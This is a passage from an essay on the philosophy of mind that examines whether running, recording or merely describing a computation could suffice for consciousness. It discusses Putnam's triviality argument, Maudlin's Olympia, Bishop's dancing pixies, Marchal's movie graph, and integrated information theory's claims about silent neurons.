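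Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong machines for describing a mind, because their states can only follow one another in fixed chains that end in loops. A videotape of somebody's life also goes through a fixed series of states, and he denies that it would be a cognitive system, because a cognitive system must be able to go on in more than one way.

Inputs can rule out an implementation. A clock does not implement the counter with its hold switch, because the clock keeps ticking when the switch is on. Putnam accepted that his theorem does not cover automata with inputs and outputs of specific physical kinds. He claimed instead that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. Chalmers replies that Putnam has again matched the system to only one run of the automaton, but he also finds a way to repair the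 argument.

The repair is to add a complete record of the inputs. Suppose a paper tape records the position of the hold switch at each tick and does nothing else. A counter that starts at 00 and receives "off, off, on" would go to 01, then 10, and stay at 10. We map the tape that reads "off, off, on" to 10, and do the same for every other possible record. If the next entry is "off", the tape moves to a state that we have mapped to 11, as the counter's rule requires. The tape satisfies every conditional in the definition without counting anything, because whoever writes the mapping works out the count for each record.

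Chalmers gives the example of a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives. A second machine works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it implements the second. So the definition still makes internal organization almost irrelevant. In Putnam's view, functionalism then collapses into behaviourism, which holds that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers admits that the collapse is nearly complete for these automata. On this definition, two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record inputs.

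### Machines with separate parts

Chalmers thinks this account lacks any requirement about how the system's parts affect one another, so he uses *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of components. The counter becomes one if we treat its two digits as separate components. At each tick with the switch off, the right digit changes, and the left digit changes if the right digit was 1. To implement this automaton, a system needs a distinct physical region for each digit, and it must respond correctly to every combination of left digit, right digit and switch position.

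The paper tape no longer qualifies. Mapping one tape to the left digit and a second tape to the right works while both have the same record, but the definition also covers cases in which they differ. Suppose the first tape is blank, which makes the left digit 0, and the second has one "off" on it, which makes the right digit 1. The system is then in state 01, so if the switch is off, the left digit should become 1. But the first tape now has a single "off" on it, which we mapped to 0, so the left digit stays 0. The first tape can't respond correctly because nothing connects it to the second.

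In a real counter, the digits are wired together, so the left digit would respond to the right one even in combinations that never arise. A brain's components would have to meet vastly more such conditions, which is why Chalmers expects very few physical systems to implement a complex automaton with separate parts. On this definition, a rock surely implements something simple, such as an automaton with a single state, but it would be extraordinary for it to implement a person's organization.

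### How secure the stricter definition is

Sprevak questions whether Chalmers can justify the distinction between automata with separate parts and those without. We can turn a list of components into a single number by using the components as powers of different primes. The counter's state becomes 2^left × 3^right, so instead of cycling through 00, 01, 10 and 11, it cycles through 1, 3, 2 and 6, which are states with no separate parts. Putnam's argument applies to this second description, so the distinction depends entirely on Chalmers's demand that the components correspond to independent parts of the physical system.

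Chalmers takes independent parts to be separate regions of space. Sprevak argues that computing does not require separate regions, because different radio frequencies can carry different components through the same place, and a program can move its data around a computer's memory. He also argues that separate regions are not sufficient. Each region of a rock is itself an open physical system, so by Putnam's argument it implements any automaton we like. We can then treat the physical influences between regions as the inputs and outputs that connect these automata.

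Sprevak says it isn't hard to give this construction the counterfactual force that Chalmers requires, but the two tapes suggest that doing so would take a lot of extra record-keeping. If the first tape also recorded everything on the second, we could map this fuller record to the correct left digit, and the mismatch would disappear. So even the stricter definition allows some strange implementations, in which the parts keep complete records of one another and the mapping assigns computational states to those records. Neighbouring regions of a rock do affect each other, but Sprevak does not show that they keep such records, and the random motion of the atoms would probably blur them.

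His own suggestion is to define independent parts by what they represent. This may help cognitive scientists, but it would help a theory of consciousness only if something other than a conscious interpreter could determine what the parts represent.

Matthias Scheutz doubts that counterfactual support can be a criterion for accepting an interpretation of a system, because real computers also fail in some circumstances, such as a strong magnetic field. His *Do Walls Compute After All?* criticises a reply to Searle by the philosopher Jack Copeland, who accepts an interpretation only if nobody constructed it after the fact and it gives the right answers about what the system would have done. Scheutz also extends Putnam's construction to automata with inputs by treating the physical conditions at a wall's surface as the input. Whatever those conditions are in the third interval, for example, they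 count as the third symbol.

The comparison with magnetic fields is weak because Chalmers allows exceptions for extraordinary circumstances. A computer that gives wrong answers near a strong magnet would still give right answers to many questions that nobody happened to ask. Scheutz acknowledges that his labels are not systematically related to conditions at the wall's surface, and that he defines them only for a particular string of inputs. He says that the counterfactual requirement is "vacuously satisfied", which concedes that the wall would not respond to different symbols in any useful sense. He concludes only that we need a better theory of implementation, not that walls really compute.

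In a later paper that Shagrir describes, Scheutz argues that Putnam's result can return as long as we may group physical states however we like. He proposes that we first choose a physical theory, such as the theory of electrical circuits, which already groups states into types. A system can then implement only automata that are no more complex than the one that captures its causal structure under that grouping. Shagrir thinks this works for computer scientists, who can choose a theory to suit their purposes. But someone who wants to explain minds can't choose one grouping for humans and a different one for rocks on the grounds that humans have minds.

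We can also judge the counterfactual requirement by counting what it excludes. A machine with four states and a two-position switch has eight combinations of state and input, each of which can lead to any of the four states, so there are 4^8, or 65,536, possible automata. Every possible relabelling of the counter's states and switch positions produces only 12 of them. For a machine with 256 states and the same kind of switch, relabelling produces at most one in every 2^2411 possible automata.

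Philosophers have used this kind of count to defend the requirement, since the requirement rules out all but a tiny fraction of the automata a system could implement if we could rearrange its causes at will. But 12 is still too many for anyone who wants a physical system to have exactly one computation. The count also assumes that each formal state corresponds to one physical state. A system can implement far more automata if we can group many physical states together, as we did with the paper tape.

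These objections show that nobody has a complete definition of implementation, but they don't restore Putnam's original theorem. A rock that merely passes through a series of states does not implement the counter, because it would not stop when someone turned on the hold switch.

### Relabelling the adder

Suppose, then, that we have a circuit that meets any reasonable standard for implementing the adder. We have been counting a high voltage as 1. If we count it as 0 instead, on all four wires, the same circuit has a different table:

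| Input voltages | Output voltages (A, then B) | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low, low | 00 → 00 | 11 → 11 |
| Low, high | High, low | 01 → 10 | 10 → 01 |
| High, low | High, low | 10 → 10 | 01 → 01 |
| High, high | Low, high | 11 → 01 | 00 → 10 |

This applies Harnad's swap of "and" with "or" to a working circuit. Output B is now OR, because it is 1 when at least one input is 1, and output A is the negation of XOR, because it is 1 when the inputs are equal. If we still treat B as the carry, the device computes the sum of its two inputs plus one. Yet the voltages and the connections between them have not changed.

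We could also choose the labels for each wire separately. There are 16 ways to do this, and each gives a different table. If we may also choose which output to call A, the number rises to 32. Swapping 0 and 1 on every wire never turns the adder into the comparator, but counting high as 0 on the second input only and then exchanging the names of the outputs does.

But no relabelling turns the circuit into the broken device whose outputs are stuck at 0 and 1, because the circuit's output voltages change when its inputs change. The circuit therefore has at most 32 readings, compared with 256 for a row of eight pebbles.

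### Two computations in the same voltages

Shagrir describes a gate that can be read as computing either AND or OR. Its inputs and output fall into three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. If only high voltages count as 1, the gate computes AND. If middle voltages count as 1 too, it computes OR. Both readings treat higher voltages as 1 and lower ones as 0, and differ only in the threshold between them.

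A second gate computes AND under both readings, because its output is high only if both inputs are high and low if either input is low. But the bits it is processing can differ between the two readings. If both inputs and the output are at 3 volts, the gate is turning 0 and 0 into 0 under one reading, but 1 and 1 into 1 under the other.

If engineers connected four of these gates in series, alternating the two kinds, the circuit would compute AND four times under one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other. Shagrir argues that with enough such gates we could build one machine that implements two different automata, each complex enough for a mind. On the computational theory, the machine would have two minds. It could also implement the same mind twice, with one copy seeing a red ball while the other sees a blue one.

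Chalmers accepts that one lump of matter could have more than one mind, as a powerful computer might if it ran two sophisticated AI programs at once. Shagrir finds the result more damaging and concludes that the right computation is probably not sufficient for a mind. He rejects the reply that only the most detailed automaton counts, here the one that tracks all three ranges. He calls this condition ad hoc and says that under it, someone whose neurons turned out to have three levels of activity instead of two would no longer count as having a mind.

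However, this is a much smaller problem than near-panpsychism. Shagrir agrees that few physical systems implement any complex automaton. Those with two equally complex readings are special cases that somebody could build, and they give us no reason to expect minds in pails of water.

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that some ambiguity is unavoidable. According to their theorem, a modest version of Putnam's, some systems complex enough to compute implement more than one computation at once, even under stricter definitions of implementation. They illustrate this with a system that passes through eight states. Assigning 1 and 0 to alternate states gives 10101010, while assigning 1 to the first four and 0 to the rest gives 11110000.

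Hemmo and Shenker trace this to statistical mechanics, the part of physics that relates the behaviour of large systems to the exact states of their particles. A thermometer and a voltmeter sort the same exact states into different groups. Physics allows infinitely many such groupings, and none of them is more real than the others. We notice only some of them because our bodies are physically sensitive to only some features of the world.

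They accept that the only way to single out one computation is to identify kinds of mental state with kinds of physical state. But a computationalist can't easily adopt this solution, because it would mean giving up the idea that the same mind could exist in a different material.

Their analysis also applies to descriptions. They define a computation as a physical system's dynamics, meaning how its exact state changes over time, together with an assignment of values such as 0 and 1. This implies that assigning the values 00101001 to eight marks does not make the marks compute anything, because the assignment is only half of a computation. They credit this analysis partly to a 2019 paper, and Percy cites a 2019 paper of theirs, *The Physics of Implementing Logic*, as an argument against conscious blueprints.

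A sheet of paper has dynamics because its atoms never stop moving. On Putnam's loose definition, a sheet with the adder written on it therefore implements the adder. A blank sheet does too, so Putnam's theorem cannot support the view that a written algorithm is conscious because of the writing on the sheet.

### Percy's three choices

Percy thinks physics leaves three choices open about a running system. The two tables for the adder illustrate the one he calls *meaning assignment*, and so does the choice of number system. An output of 100 could stand for a hundred apples if we read it in decimal, or for four permutations in binary.

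*Mechanism designation* is the choice of which features count as inputs and outputs. For example, we can treat the adder as only an XOR gate or only an AND gate by ignoring one of its outputs. If we hold the second input at 1 and vary the first, output A reverses the first input and output B copies it. Percy also describes a grandfather clock, which normally divides half a day into 12 equal parts. Its two hands overlap 11 times in the same period, at equal intervals, so someone who has to take 11 evenly spaced pills could time them by the overlaps.

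*Environment delineation* is the choice of where the system ends. Percy imagines a blind person who types a sum into a laptop. The laptop displays the sum, and a robot reads the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. We could treat the laptop and the robot as two systems, each with its own algorithm, or as one system with one algorithm. We can't decide between these by looking for a fully isolated system, because nobody can shield anything from gravity.

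Percy concludes that the first choice does not undermine theories that tie experience to causal structure. Relabelling the adder's voltages doesn't change which voltages cause which, so these theories imply the same thing about experience under either labelling. The problem is worse for theories that require a conscious state to represent something. If nothing inside the system determines what its states represent, such theories may imply that nothing is conscious.

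Percy is right about swapping 0 and 1, but his verdict is less secure for Shagrir's gates, which he puts in the same category. A series of four ANDs has a different structure from AND, OR, AND, OR, even though the voltages are the same. A causal theory can give a single verdict only if it also includes a rule for how finely to divide the physical states.

Percy thinks the second choice leads to near-panpsychism only if the causal structures needed for consciousness are common, and he says we should investigate how common they are rather than guess. A billion grains of sand on a flat surface can form an enormous number of patterns, but each grain can fall to the surface only once, so it is hard to see how anyone could link them into logic gates. We therefore can't infer much about how many mechanisms an object contains from the number of patterns it can form.

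The third choice worries him more. A person standing in a river is causally connected to it, so the two form a larger system that contains everything that makes the person conscious. If every way of drawing the boundary is equally good, then wherever there is one conscious system, there seem to be a huge number of overlapping ones. This would be near-panpsychism by Percy's definition, but all the extra systems would include a brain or something equally capable, so the argument doesn't imply that a river is conscious when nobody is in it.

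### What descriptions leave open

Percy claims that the problem of meaning assignment returns in full if a theory no longer requires execution. Simple relabelling is fairly harmless in a running system because it doesn't change the causal structure. A written algorithm has no causal structure, so changing languages changes which state leads to which, as well as what the states are called.

So descriptions face a bigger problem than the one that Percy says returns. Suppose an engineer claims that the adder circuit is the broken device with constant outputs. We can refute her by changing an input and measuring the output. But if she claims that 00101001 describes the broken device, no experiment on the paper will prove her wrong, and we can only object to her choice of language.

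Someone who thinks a description can be conscious could reply that a circuit also needs a mapping before we can say what it computes. This is true, and the paper tape shows that an elaborate mapping can supply most of the computation. But even the tape had to respond correctly to every position of the hold switch, whereas the 16 digits that describe the counter don't have to respond to anything.

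A single run, though, doesn't fully settle which state leads to which. When both of the adder's inputs are high, the run goes through only one row of the table, and its log fits 63 other devices as well. Those devices differ from the adder in how they would have responded to the three pairs of inputs it didn't receive, and some of the wiring responsible for its responses to those pairs may have played no part in this run. A theory that relies on execution to avoid the problem of arbitrary languages must therefore explain how unused wiring can matter to an experience. The philosophers Mark Bishop and Tim Maudlin have both denied that it can.

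## Recordings, unused parts and idle machines

Only a few of the adder's parts can be idle during a run. In a computation complex enough for a mind, most of the machinery would be idle at any moment because the states and inputs that would activate it don't occur, and it is hard to see what the idle parts could contribute to anyone's experience.

A running machine has activity, because things happen in it, and counterfactual structure, because different things would have happened if its inputs or earlier states had been different. A blueprint has neither, but a system can have one without the other. A film of a run has activity when somebody plays it but no counterfactual structure, while a machine that is switched on and waiting has counterfactual structure but almost no activity. If either could be conscious, consciousness would require less than a full run, and it would be a little more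 plausible that a blueprint could be conscious.

### Maudlin's Olympia

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) asks how little a machine could do and still be conscious according to the computational theory. His argument does not rely on the feeling that beer cans or water pipes are the wrong material for a mind. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water could give rise to a toothache, but equally incomprehensible that impulses in neurons do.

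Maudlin begins with a machine called Klara, which runs a program that is supposed to be enough for some experience, such as a toothache. Klara is a Turing machine, so it reads and changes symbols on a tape one at a time, following a table of rules. It can be made of anything, and Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough counts as 1 and an empty one as 0.

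Suppose Klara runs a toy program that reverses each trough in turn, and the four troughs start as full, empty, empty, full. Klara empties the first, fills the next two and empties the last. Maudlin then describes a much simpler machine, Olympia, that can make the same changes. Olympia has an arm that travels along the row with a hose running. At the first and last troughs, the arm hits a rod that opens the drain, and at the other two the hose fills the trough. The arm does this whatever the troughs contain, so if the second trough had started full, Olympia would have left it full, whereas Klara would have emptied it.

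Most programs return to earlier places on the tape, so Maudlin lines up the troughs in the order Klara visits them. When Klara visits the same place twice, he uses two troughs joined by a pipe. An arm that moves steadily to the right can then reproduce any finite run.

Maudlin next gives Olympia the counterfactual structure she lacks. For each of the run's four steps, he adds a copy of Klara, frozen at that step by a wooden block between its gears. A fifth copy is ready to carry on when the arm reaches the end. A chain connects the block in each of the first four copies to a float in the corresponding trough. Each float sits at the level the water will have during the recorded run, so it stays still in that run. If the second trough had been full, its float would have risen and pulled out the block. That copy of Klara would have taken over, while another chain stopped the arm.

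Maudlin's argument runs as follows:

1. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.
2. A system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other states of the tape.
3. Klara runs a program that is enough for a toothache, so any other machine that runs it in the same way has a toothache too.
4. Without the copies, Olympia would do the same thing whatever was on the tape. She is not running the program, and what she computes is too trivial for a toothache.
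5. With the copies attached, Olympia would respond correctly to every tape. She is running the program, so she has a toothache.
6. On the original tape, none of the copies moves. Olympia's activity is the same with and without them.
7. By step 1, she therefore has a toothache in both cases or in neither, which contradicts steps 4 and 5.

Maudlin thinks a computationalist can't give up either the claim that the right program is enough for consciousness or the claim that a conscious system must compute something nontrivial. The only claim left to reject is step 1, which philosophers call the *supervenience* of experience on activity. Maudlin supports step 1 by pointing out that experiences happen at definite times, and that stimulating part of someone's brain can cause a pain or a visual experience at that moment.

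A computationalist could defend step 1 by saying that the copies do change Olympia's activity, since they change what would have happened. Maudlin replies with a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, it follows the same path for the same reasons, although a ball launched differently would go somewhere else. So changing what would have happened need not change the actual activity.

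He also makes the change to Olympia as small as possible. Suppose we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them. If a chain ever pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal. No chain does, but Olympia has lost her counterfactual structure, so the computational theory implies that her toothache is gone. Or suppose the chains slowly rust over many runs. Once they became too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache would have to stop, though nothing else in the machine had changed.

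Maudlin applies the same reasoning to brains. If researchers recorded the activity of every neuron in someone's brain during two periods, and the recordings matched exactly, he thinks they should surely infer that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist would first have to check whether a connection that played no part in the recorded activity had been cut between the two periods.

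He concludes that running a program isn't sufficient for having a mind, though it may still be necessary. He allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious. He suggests that the pattern of causal processes that actually occur may matter as well as the program, and a slack chain takes part in no such process.

Maudlin's argument doesn't support the idea that a written algorithm could be conscious. If experience depends only on activity, a sheet of paper with a mind's algorithm on it has the same experiences as a blank sheet, presumably none. The argument also doesn't need Putnam's claim that ordinary objects implement every computation. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes the counterfactual requirement already rules that claim out.

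Step 1 is still open to question. A cut connection is a physical difference, so someone can think it matters without believing in anything non-physical. They could say that experience depends on the brain's whole physical state, including how its parts are disposed to behave. Maudlin answers that this leaves it a mystery how a piece of metal that touches nothing could end a toothache. That is a real mystery, but it is much less puzzling that unused things can affect other properties, as when a lifeboat that nobody uses makes a voyage safe. The argument assumes that a toothache, unlike safety, consists entirely of what happens at the time.

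### Deleting the unused parts

In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop removes idle machinery instead of adding it. He imagines a robot, R1, whose program lets it respond to many inputs, and supposes that this gives it experiences. R1 is at a basketball game, looking at the players' bright red uniforms. Because we know all the inputs it will receive, we can delete the transitions it won't use at each branch of the program, one at a time, until the program can only go through one fixed series of states.

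In the two-digit counter, for example, four ticks with the hold switch off use four of the eight transitions. The other four apply only when the switch is on, and we can replace them one by one so that the counter advances even when the switch is on. After all four replacements, the switch has no effect, but the original four ticks are the same as before.

Bishop considers two ways the robot could lose its experience of red. If the experience vanished suddenly, the loss of one unused transition would wipe out all of it. If it faded gradually, changes to parts of the program that the robot never executes would make it duller. He calls this "a form of dualism" and concludes that the final robot, R2, has the same experiences as R1.

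The charge of dualism is too strong, because deleting an instruction physically changes the robot's memory. Like Maudlin, Bishop needs the further premise that a physical change can't affect experience unless it affects activity. The argument does show that anyone who rejects this premise must explain how the number of available responses relates to the experience, and there is no obvious answer for a run with a billion branches.

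Bishop reports Chalmers's objection that R2, unlike R1, is not sensitive to its inputs and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with a robot whose camera is damaged, so that the memory holding its latest image always contains red. This robot no longer responds to the colours around it, but its program is unchanged and reads the same kind of data as before, so it presumably still experiences red, as a person might in a hallucination. However, the damage only fixes the program's input, and the program would still have responded differently if the memory had contained blue. The example shows that experience could continue after a robot stops responding to its surroundings, but not that it could continue if the program's unused transitions were removed.

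Bishop also uses Putnam's proof to argue that any open physical system reproduces the trace of one run of an automaton, for known inputs over a limited period. This is a weaker claim than that a rock implements every automaton. Chalmers objects that Putnam matches only one trace, but Bishop thinks one trace is all that an experience needs. He concludes that if a robot is conscious because of its program, so is everything else, and there are "little pixies dancing everywhere". He means this as a reductio of the computational theory.

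Hofstadter objected to such mappings because we can write them only after the run. Bishop answers that we can run the robot a second time with the same inputs, and we already know the trace by then, so we can write the mapping beforehand. This solves the timing problem, but we still have to copy the trace into the mapping.

The argument has a more serious gap between the robot and the rock. Bishop first describes R2 as a robot that gets its states from an open physical system through Putnam's mapping, and later as what remains of R1 after the deletions. These are different machines. After the deletions, each of the robot's states still causes the next through the working of its own parts. The rock's states do not cause one another in this way, and only our list connects them to the robot's. So even if every deletion is harmless, the argument reaches only a clockwork robot, not the rock.

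### The filmed graph

The mathematician Bruno Marchal published a related argument in French in 1988. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. A network of artificial neurons sits in a glass plate. The neurons exchange signals by light, and the network runs a conscious computation.
2. Somebody films the network during the run.
3. They cut some of the connections and project the film onto the plate, so that its light triggers each disconnected neuron at the right moment.
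4. They go on until no neuron affects any other. The network passes through the same states as before, so if experience depends on physical activity, it is still conscious.
5. The plate now has no effect on anything, so we can remove it and leave the film running.
6. The projector's lamp isn't doing anything useful either, so we can switch it off.
7. Only a moving strip of film remains. But motion is relative, so a strip that moves past an observer is no different from a still strip with an observer moving past it.

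The film would then be conscious whenever somebody moved past it, and not otherwise. Standish calls this an absurdity, as Marchal intends.

In a message to an online mailing list, Bruno Marchal (2009) says that his argument and Maudlin's show that consciousness isn't related to physical activity at all. He argues that if we tie consciousness to a physical implementation, we end up tying it to a description of the computation, which "is just not a computation at all" because it lacks the logical relations between the steps. Marchal keeps the computational theory and locates consciousness in those relations, which he takes to be immaterial. He therefore doesn't conclude that films are conscious, and he agrees with Percy that descriptions are not enough. His own view is closer to Tegmark's and Moravec's, but he adds that the mathematics of computation must explain physics itself.

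Step 5 is doubtful. We can remove Olympia's copies of Klara because they never move. The neurons in the plate no longer affect anything, but they still change state when the film's light reaches them. Someone who thinks experience depends on the neurons' activity can accept everything up to step 4 and say that the experience ends when we remove the plate.

Such a person still has to believe that a set of completely disconnected neurons can be conscious. The situation is the same as in Zuboff's story, except that a film replaces the cartridges, and a computationalist can reject step 3 for the same reason as before. Maudlin makes this reply to Zuboff. He designed Olympia to be harder to dismiss, since its attachments preserve the conditionals that the cartridges destroy.

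Standish has a different worry, which is that the film exists because of the original run and would have been different if that run had been different. So even if the film is somehow connected with an experience, the experience may belong to the original run. The same was true of Egan's scrambled Copy. According to Standish, Marchal answers that playing the film does not attach the experience to the time and place of the showing.

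### Replies to Maudlin

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle argues that Maudlin confuses a program with the particular calculations it performs. She compares Olympia to a machine that multiplies numbers using water levels in tanks. If one of its inputs always happens to be zero, the machine only has to empty tanks, and the parts for other calculations stay idle. By Maudlin's reasoning, we would have to say both that the idle parts are needed for multiplication and that they can't be relevant to it, yet nobody concludes that a computational theory of multiplication is impossible.

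Her solution is to distinguish multiplying two particular numbers, which depends only on present activity, from running a multiplication program, which also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers. Similarly, she says that having a particular conscious state depends on what happens at the time, while being a conscious system requires the ability to have other states in other circumstances. On this view, Olympia without her attachments has the experience but is not a conscious system.

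The comparison with multiplication is weaker than it looks. We can accept that whether a machine multiplies depends on what it would do with other numbers, because nobody thinks multiplying has to be complete in the moment, as a toothache seems to be. Hardcastle avoids the contradiction only by giving up Maudlin's requirement that a conscious state involve a nontrivial computation.

That has an implication that is hard to accept. She imagines the wind blowing the leaves in her garden into a pattern that briefly mimics the state her brain was in when she woke up, and she accepts that the leaves would then have her experience of waking. But if a momentary arrangement of leaves is enough, it is hard to say why an arrangement that lasts all afternoon, or one made of ink, would not be. She meant her reply to save ordinary computationalism, but of all the replies it comes closest to implying that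 a static trace is conscious. It also brings back the problem of arbitrary languages, since leaves match a brain state only under some mapping.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to respect Maudlin's step 1 without going this far. He proposes that running a computation depends on changes in the intrinsic properties of the machine's material, which include dispositions. A glass is fragile now because of how its atoms are bonded, whether or not anyone ever drops it. On Klein's account, a system doesn't have to be ready for every possible input, and can implement a program running on some inputs but not others.

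For the adder, this means that a circuit with both inputs high can carry out that row of the table even if we have cut the wires for the other three. It matters only that the parts involved respond to one another because of their own properties. An unused connection elsewhere in a brain would then make no difference, and Maudlin thinks it shouldn't. The copies of Klara would make no difference either, so the verdict on Olympia should be the same with or without them. She probably isn't running Klara's program in either case, because the placing of the rods determines what happens to each trough, and the arm isn't disposed to respond to the water.

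In a later paper, *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein accepts that Olympia computes but puts her in a different class of machine. He compares her to what Alan Turing called an O-machine, which gets some of its answers from an "oracle" instead of working them out. Olympia's oracle is the recording built into her rods. Klein therefore argues that claims about her don't threaten theories of mind based on ordinary Turing machines, even though with her attachments she would behave like such a machine on other tapes.

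Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's 2008 proposal fails. Computationalists need to require sensitivity to inputs in order to exclude rocks and pails of water, but that requirement conflicts with the idea that experience depends on activity. Bishop's deletions show why a compromise is difficult. If a system can implement a program on a single input, the clockwork robot seems to implement one, and Klein then needs a way to exclude a clock that only ticks through the same number of states. His appeal to the material's own dispositions could exclude the clock, but only with a rule for which dispositions the program requires.

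Others deny that Olympia's attachments are inert. Standish points out that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, every possible outcome of a quantum process occurs in some branch, so in some branches the water is at a different level and a copy of Klara starts moving. The attachments would then affect what physically happens across all the branches taken together, and so would a piece of metal between the gears. But this reply makes someone's toothache here depend on events in branches that can't noticeably affect them, which is as strange as making it depend on an idle chain. Standish does not think the reply saves materialism, because he believes another of Marchal's arguments defeats materialism in any multiverse rich enough for the reply to work.

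The attachments arguably also play some causal role in a single universe. The floats stay still because the water holds them in place, and the arm keeps moving partly because no chain has stopped it. Maudlin allows that the floats may be part of the activity. But the strip of metal never touches anything, and rust changes none of the forces on the floats, so this objection does not apply to his smaller changes.

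Jesse Mazer, whose message Marchal was answering, suggests that even without her attachments, Olympia has more structure than Maudlin admits. When two troughs share a pipe, emptying one also empties another that the arm will reach later, and these links differ from program to program. Mazer proposes defining causal structure by which actual events follow from which others under the laws of nature, without reference to what would have happened under other circumstances. The links are real, but the arm treats a trough the same way however much water has arrived through the pipe, whereas Klara's later actions depend on that amount.

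The table applies the principle behind each reply to four cases. In the film case, a film is projected onto a circuit whose connections have all been cut.

| Is it conscious? | Blueprint | Film | Olympia alone | Olympia with attachments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcastle | No | It has the experience but is not a conscious system | It has the experience but is not a conscious system | Yes |
| Klein | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
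| Attachments are not inert | No | No | No | Yes |

The disagreements are about films and Olympia. None of the replies implies that a blueprint is conscious, because a page of rules does not go through the states of a run and its parts are not disposed to produce them. Only Hardcastle's garden leaves hint at a static experience, and they match a brain state, so they are more like one entry in a trace than a program text.

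### Inactive but able to act

Integrated information theory, whose main proponent is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that an idle system could be conscious, even with none of its elements doing anything. The theory's requirements for a physical system are based on the properties that its proponents consider essential to experience. According to the theory, experience depends on a system's power to affect itself, particularly on how far its parts, taken as a whole, constrain one another's past and future states. The theory isn't computational, because two machines can compute the same function while their parts affect one another in different ways. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) gives the example of the cerebellum. It has more neurons than the cortex, but according to the theory it contributes nothing to experience, because it consists of separate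 modules and signals mostly travel through it in one direction.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) distinguishes an *inactive* unit, which is off but could have been on, from an *inactivated* one, which is stuck off. In a small example system, the paper first switches one unit, E, off and then fixes it off permanently. Switching E off changes the system's structure of causes and effects, so it would change the experience. Fixing E off removes it from that structure, because it no longer has alternative states. The paper infers that a system whose units are all inactive can support an experience, while one whose units are all inactivated cannot.

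Smoke alarms can be wired together so that each goes off if another does. They may all be silent for years. If somebody takes out the batteries, they are still silent, but now none of them would respond to the others. According to integrated information theory, these two situations are very different, though nothing happens in either. The hanging strips of metal affect Olympia in the same way as removing the batteries, since they turn copies of Klara that are inactive but able to act into copies that can't act. So the theory implies what Maudlin finds incredible, that an object which touches nothing could change an experience.

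*Consciousness* (2014) explains why silent neurons should matter. According to integrated information theory, information lies in the structure that the whole system specifies, and a neuron that could have fired but stays silent helps to specify that structure. Similarly, you can learn something from the absence of an alarm only if the alarms are working. Many neuroscientists assume instead that a neuron contributes to experience by sending a signal to the rest of the brain.

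This would mean that experience doesn't require anything to happen, but a written description still wouldn't qualify as conscious, because the theory requires units that can act on one another. The digits on a page can't do that, just as a wiring diagram of the smoke alarms can't sound an alarm. The cells of a powered memory chip have some effects on one another, but these depend on the chip's circuitry and voltages, not on what anyone takes the stored bits to describe. The gates of an unplugged computer can't respond to one another until the power returns.

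### Silencing neurons that are already silent

Some evidence suggests that how a brain would respond to stimulation is related to whether it is conscious. *Consciousness* describes experiments that use a magnetic coil outside the skull to induce a pulse of current in the cortex. In conscious people, the pulse sets off a complex response that spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep, under several anaesthetics and in some patients with brain damage, the response stays local or is the same everywhere. The paper presents this as a confirmed prediction of integrated information theory. But the experiments compare brains whose ongoing activity also differs, so they can't show that the unused capacity to respond matters in itself.

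A sharper test would change only the capacity and keep the activity the same. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) says that, according to the theory, changing the connections in the relevant part of the brain should change experience even if the activity stays the same. Maudlin also considers cutting a connection without changing the activity, but he predicts that experience would stay the same.

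The international project INTREPID is attempting something close to this. It is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments beforehand. The project's web page, University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID*, lists integrated information theory, active inference, and neurorepresentationalism, which Cyriel Pennartz leads. On the last two theories, the brain works by predicting its sensory input. One of the main issues, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), is whether inactive neurons could contribute to consciousness.

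*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* is a protocol for one of the experiments. Optogenetics makes selected neurons sensitive to light, so that researchers can use light to control them. In mice that have to respond to visual stimuli, the team will inactivate a patch of visual cortex that does not respond to those stimuli and whose neurons are firing very little or not at all. They will test whether this changes how the mice perceive the spatial arrangement of the stimuli. Integrated information theory predicts a change, while the two rival theories predict none.

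The prediction is about space because the theory attributes our sense of extended space to the way neighbouring parts of the visual cortex are connected. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (August 2026) says that disabling a patch of this cortex should leave a blank and also warp the space around it, as if the surrounding regions had been "sewn together". Two dots on either side of the gap might therefore look closer together than before. The paper still describes the prediction as under test, as the paper on toy models did a year earlier.

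Bartlett (2022), in *Does integrated information theory make testable predictions about the role of silent neurons in consciousness?*, asks whether predictions of this kind can be tested. One difficulty is that a mouse can show what it perceives only by moving, and its muscles respond only to neurons that fire. If inactivating the silent neurons changes only what they could have done, every other neuron will fire as it would have anyway, and the mouse will make the same choices even if its experience has changed. If it makes different choices, some neurons must have fired differently, and a critic can attribute the change in perception to those neurons.

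A positive result would therefore be suggestive but not decisive. It would be strongest if the inactivated patch had been almost completely silent and the mice misjudged distances in the way integrated information theory predicts, since rival theories give no obvious reason to expect that pattern. A negative result would count against the theory as its supporters have applied it to these mice, because they agreed in advance that perception should change in a way that affects behaviour. It would not prove Maudlin's first step, because an experience could in principle change without affecting what the mouse does.

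## What could fix the right language

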